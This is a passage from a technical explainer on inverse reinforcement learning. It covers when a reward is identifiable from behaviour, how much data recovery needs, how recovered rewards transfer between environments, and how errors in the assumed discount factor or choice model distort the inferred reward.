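The proof uses Weyl's inequality, which implies that adding an error matrix to a matrix changes each of its singular values by at most the largest singular value of the error. The right side of the condition bounds the error in the stacked matrix. If $\hat\sigma$ is larger than this bound, the true singular value can't be zero.

The theorem as printed refers to the second-smallest *eigenvalue*, but the correct quantity is the singular value, which the proof uses. Only square matrices have eigenvalues, and the stacked matrix has $mn$ rows and $2n$ columns, so it is square only when there are exactly two actions.

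Theorem 9 gives the amount of data needed. If the observer has $N$ records of each action, spread evenly over the states, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every transition matrix has an error of at most

$$n\sqrt{\frac{\log(nm/\delta)}{2N}}+\frac{2(n+1)\log(nm/\delta)}{3N}.$$

For large $N$ the first term dominates, so halving the error takes about four times as many records. The table applies both theorems to the two rooms with $\delta=0.05$. It assumes that the observer's estimates equal the true values but that the observer doesn't know this.

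| Discount factors | Second-smallest singular value | Largest error allowed | Records per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.157 | 460 |
| 0.5 and 0.51 | 0.0089 | 0.0088 | 116,000 |

An environment that misses the threshold may still be identifiable, because the theorem gives only a sufficient condition for the rank to be high enough. The theorem also concerns only the transitions. The policy doesn't appear in the matrix, but errors in the policy still affect the recovered reward and can be the greater obstacle.

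### An identifiable reward that is hard to recover

Suppose that in rooms A and B, action $a$ always switches rooms, while action $b$ leaves the agent in place with probability 0.01 and otherwise switches rooms. The agent starts in A and makes two decisions, with $\gamma=\lambda=1$ and $g=0$. The agent can be in either room at its last decision, so there is full access. The occupancy vectors, $(1,1)$ for $a$ and $(1.01,0.99)$ for $b$, are linearly independent, so the reward is strongly identifiable. Without the 1% chance of staying, this would be the earlier example with two doors per room, where we cannot tell from the agent's behaviour which room it prefers.

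Now let the agent earn 1 for each decision in B and nothing in A. At time 0, action $a$ takes it to B for certain, and action $b$ does so with probability 0.99. The difference in value is 0.01, so the log-odds of choosing $a$ are 0.01, and the agent chooses $a$ with probability 0.5025, compared with 0.5 for an indifferent agent.

When choices are nearly even, the log-odds estimated from $N$ observations have a standard error of about $2/\sqrt N$. So the observer needs about 40,000 runs to reduce the standard error to 0.01, the size of the effect. Dividing the estimated log-odds by the 1% chance of staying gives an estimated reward gap of about 1, with a standard error of 1. Reducing that standard error to 0.1 takes 4 million runs.

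Even this assumes the observer knows that the reward doesn't depend on the action. If it might, a small reward for taking $a$ could also explain log-odds of 0.01 at time 0. To rule this out, the observer has to compare those log-odds with the log-odds in A at the last decision, where only the immediate reward matters. But the agent is in A at that point in only about one run in 200, so collecting 40,000 such observations takes about 8 million runs. The observer also needs to estimate the probability of staying, which takes about 9,900 recorded uses of $b$ to get within 10%.

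A longer horizon doesn't strengthen the effect. With two decisions to come after the current one, the agent will almost certainly make one in each room whatever it does now, so the log-odds fall to about 0.0001. With three to come, they return to about 0.01. The log-odds keep alternating as the horizon grows, so extra decisions provide more observations per run but no clearer ones.

The non-zero singular value of $P_a-P_b$ is 0.02 here. In the example with uniformly random moves, sampling noise alone produced a value of 0.045. The observer therefore can't tell the two cases apart from a singular value without also knowing the estimation error. By Weyl's inequality applied to $P_a-P_b$, an estimated value of 0.02 certifies the rank if each transition matrix has an error below 0.01. Theorem 9 guarantees errors this small with about 89,000 records per action.

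### Angles between environments

In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour work out how much such near-failures can reduce an infinite-horizon agent's performance in a new environment. Their example shows how poor that performance can be even when the rank test succeeds.

The example has two states, 0 and 1, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The observer watches two agents. The first moves to state 0 with probability 0.75, whichever action it takes. The second moves there with probability 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises the probability to $0.25+\beta$. The pair passes the rank test for every $\beta>0$. But when $\beta$ is small, both agents choose the two actions with almost equal probability, and the reward with its sign reversed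 explains their behaviour almost as well as the true one.

Suppose a planner uses the reversed reward in a third environment, where an agent in state 0 can either stay or leave for state 1, which it can never leave. An agent with the true reward leaves state 0 with probability 0.79 at each step. With the reversed reward, it leaves with probability 0.04. The average loss over the two start states is 4.81, as the paper reports. (The printed definition of the third environment has the states the other way round, which would make the loss about 1.1.)

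Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank with principal angles. For each agent, the reward changes that can't be detected from its behaviour form an $n$-dimensional subspace. The first principal angle between two such subspaces is the smallest angle between a vector in one and a vector in the other. It is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second principal angle is the smallest such angle between vectors perpendicular to the pair that gave the first. This second angle is positive exactly when the rank is $2n-1$.

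In the two-room example with stay and move actions, discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 give a second principal angle of about 12 degrees, while 0.5 and 0.51 give about 0.46 degrees. If we ignore constants, each agent's hidden changes form a line, and the two lines cross at this angle, $\theta$. Noisy data from each agent place the reward error within some distance $d$ of that agent's line. An error within $d$ of both lines can be as large as $d/\sin(\theta/2)$, which is large for small $\theta$ because nearly parallel lines stay close together over a long distance.

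Theorem 3.10 turns this into a guarantee. If both observed agents come within $\hat\varepsilon$ of the best possible value under the recovered reward, then planning with that reward in any other environment loses at most

$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{c\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\theta_2$ is the second principal angle and $c$ depends on the regulariser, the discount factor and the range of possible rewards. The sine is squared because the loss grows with the square of the reward error. The factor $1/\sin^2(\theta_2/2)$ is about 700 times larger for discount factors of 0.5 and 0.51 than for 0.5 and 0.8.

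The constant makes the bound very loose for entropy-regularised agents. With two states, two actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $\lambda=1$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound on the loss is more than $10^{16}$ times $\hat\varepsilon$, even for perpendicular subspaces. The bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with $1/\lambda$ and with $1/(1-\gamma)$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and leave open when they can be improved.

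The dependence on the angle appears in their experiment. Two agents crossed a grid with wind from different directions, and the observer saw between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each. Stronger wind made the two environments less alike. When the angle was larger, the estimated reward was more accurate and gave better results when the wind changed direction or disappeared.

One agent is enough if the new environment is close to the old one. The bound on the loss then grows with the square of the sine of the largest principal angle between the two. In the earlier example of two rooms where actions begin to have the opposite effect 1% of the time, a planner who wrongly thought the agent was indifferent would lose only about 0.000025 in value.

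### How many demonstrations

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 algorithm requires a number of demonstrations proportional to $1/\hat\varepsilon^2$, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) improved this rate for a single fixed environment, and Villin and colleagues extended the faster rate to environments chosen one after another. With $N$ demonstrations, the error in the reward shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. The loss in value again scales with the square of that error, so it shrinks like $1/N$, and ten times as much data reduces it tenfold.

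For agents with a fixed number of decisions, Villin and colleagues use the Hessian of the optimal value as a graded form of the null-space test. Its null space contains the undetectable changes, as before, and its non-zero eigenvalues measure how much one run reveals about the detectable ones. For the near-periodic rooms, if the reward gap between A and B is the only unknown, the Hessian is the single number

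$$\tfrac14\,(0.01)^2=0.000025.$$

Its reciprocal is 40,000, the number of runs found earlier for a standard error of 1.

Their method needs more data than this because it chooses the reward whose predicted feature totals match the observed ones and doesn't use the actions directly. In the example, the feature total is the number of decisions in B. The agent reaches B by time 1 in 99.5% of runs whatever its preferences, so chance moves largely hide the effect of its choices. A short calculation shows that the method needs about 8 million runs to reach a standard error of 1, while an observer who counts actions needs 40,000. The effective dimension, a quantity in the confidence bounds, reflects this need for more data. It is 1 for a deterministic problem with one unknown and $\lambda=1$, and about 200 here.

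The bounds apply only once the data contain enough information about every detectable change, and the amount required grows with the fourth power of the horizon. For the near-periodic rooms at 95% confidence, the formula requires more than 800 billion runs. Villin and colleagues call this condition conservative, and their experiments succeeded with far less data.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates the estimation into ordinary statistical problems, using a classifier for the choice probabilities and regressions for the expected future values. Economists have long estimated dynamic discrete choice models in two similar steps. Such methods still need the logarithm of an estimated probability, which is imprecise for rare actions. With 10,000 observations, the estimated logarithm has a standard error of 0.01 for an action with probability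 0.5, but 0.1 for one with probability 0.01.

### When the model of behaviour is wrong

More data can't correct a wrong assumption about how the agent chooses. In an Oxford thesis, Skalse (2025) notes that human data differ observably from data generated under the usual assumptions. For example, people seem to discount the future hyperbolically rather than exponentially, and they often avoid risk. Skalse also argues that no realistic model of human choice will be free of error.

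Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors still let the inferred reward rank all policies correctly in the original environment. For entropy-regularised agents with an infinite horizon, they prove that only errors in $\lambda$ do. An observer who assumes twice the true $\lambda$ infers twice the true reward, up to the usual ambiguity, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

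With a fixed number of decisions, this holds only if the terminal reward is zero or constant. Suppose the observer assumes $c\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$ but uses the correct $g$. The policy fits the reward $cr$ with terminal reward $cg$. Shaping this to restore $g$ gives the inferred reward

$$cr(s,a)+(1-c)\big(g(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[g(s')\mid s,a]\big).$$

In the two-room example with actions stay and move and $\gamma=1$, consider an agent that cares only about ending in B, where $g=1$. An observer who assumes twice the true $\lambda$ will conclude that the agent also gains 1 each time it moves to B and loses 1 each time it moves away.

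Errors in the discount factor are more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that with an infinite horizon even a slight error can lead to a reward with the wrong optimal policies, because the observer may recover the reward plus any amount of potential shaping. If the potential is 1,000 in one room and 0 in the other, an error of 0.01 in $\gamma$ leaves a spurious reward of 10 for moving to the first room, which can outweigh the true reward.

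A strongly identifiable problem with a fixed horizon has no such freedom, because each assumed discount factor allows at most one reward up to a constant. Suppose the agent in the two rooms with stay and move has $\gamma=\lambda=1$, earns 1 for each decision in B and gets no terminal reward. An observer who assumes $\gamma'$ infers a reward gap of $1/\gamma'$ between the rooms. Assuming 0.99 gives a gap of about 1.01, a small error, but assuming 0.5 gives a gap of 2.

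In these rooms an observer can't detect the mistake from the data, however many decisions the agent makes. The agent can reach either room from either room, so each choice only determines where it makes its next decision. The inferred reward therefore predicts log-odds of $\gamma'\cdot 1/\gamma'=1$ for choosing B at every decision but the last, just as the true reward does. But in the near-periodic rooms, adding a third decision would make the mistake detectable with enough data. The true log-odds at the first decision are about 0.0001, while an observer who assumed $\gamma'=0.5$ and inferred a gap of 2 from the second decision would expect about 0.005.

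A hidden mistake matters when the environment changes. Suppose the agent that can stay in its room or move makes three decisions, and the first now locks it into the chosen room for the other two. The agent will choose room B with probability 0.88, but the observer who assumed 0.5 will predict 0.82.

The agent may also not be entropy-regularised. A common alternative, which Skalse and Abate call Boltzmann-rational, is an agent that chooses noisily but values each action as if all its later choices would be optimal. Suppose such an agent first goes to room X or room Y, with no reward for this choice, and then chooses one of two actions. In X the actions are worth 1 and 0, and in Y both are worth 1. The best action is worth 1 in either room, so the agent goes to each with probability one half. An entropy-regularised agent with $\lambda=1$ would prefer Y, whose soft value is 1.69, to X, whose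 soft value is 1.31. An observer who assumes entropy regularisation therefore explains the even choice by lowering the reward in Y to 0.62, and wrongly concludes that the best plan through X beats every plan through Y.

Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the standard models is robust in general to small perturbations of the policy. In the near-periodic rooms, for example, changing the probability of action $a$ at time 0 from 0.5025 to 0.4975 reverses the inferred preference between A and B. However, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the reward, but better models reduced them.

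The guarantees for predictions in new environments are less strict because they measure lost value instead of the exact ranking of policies. Villin and colleagues, as well as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, extend their bounds to agents that are not quite optimal under the assumed model by adding an error term that depends on how far the agents are from optimal.
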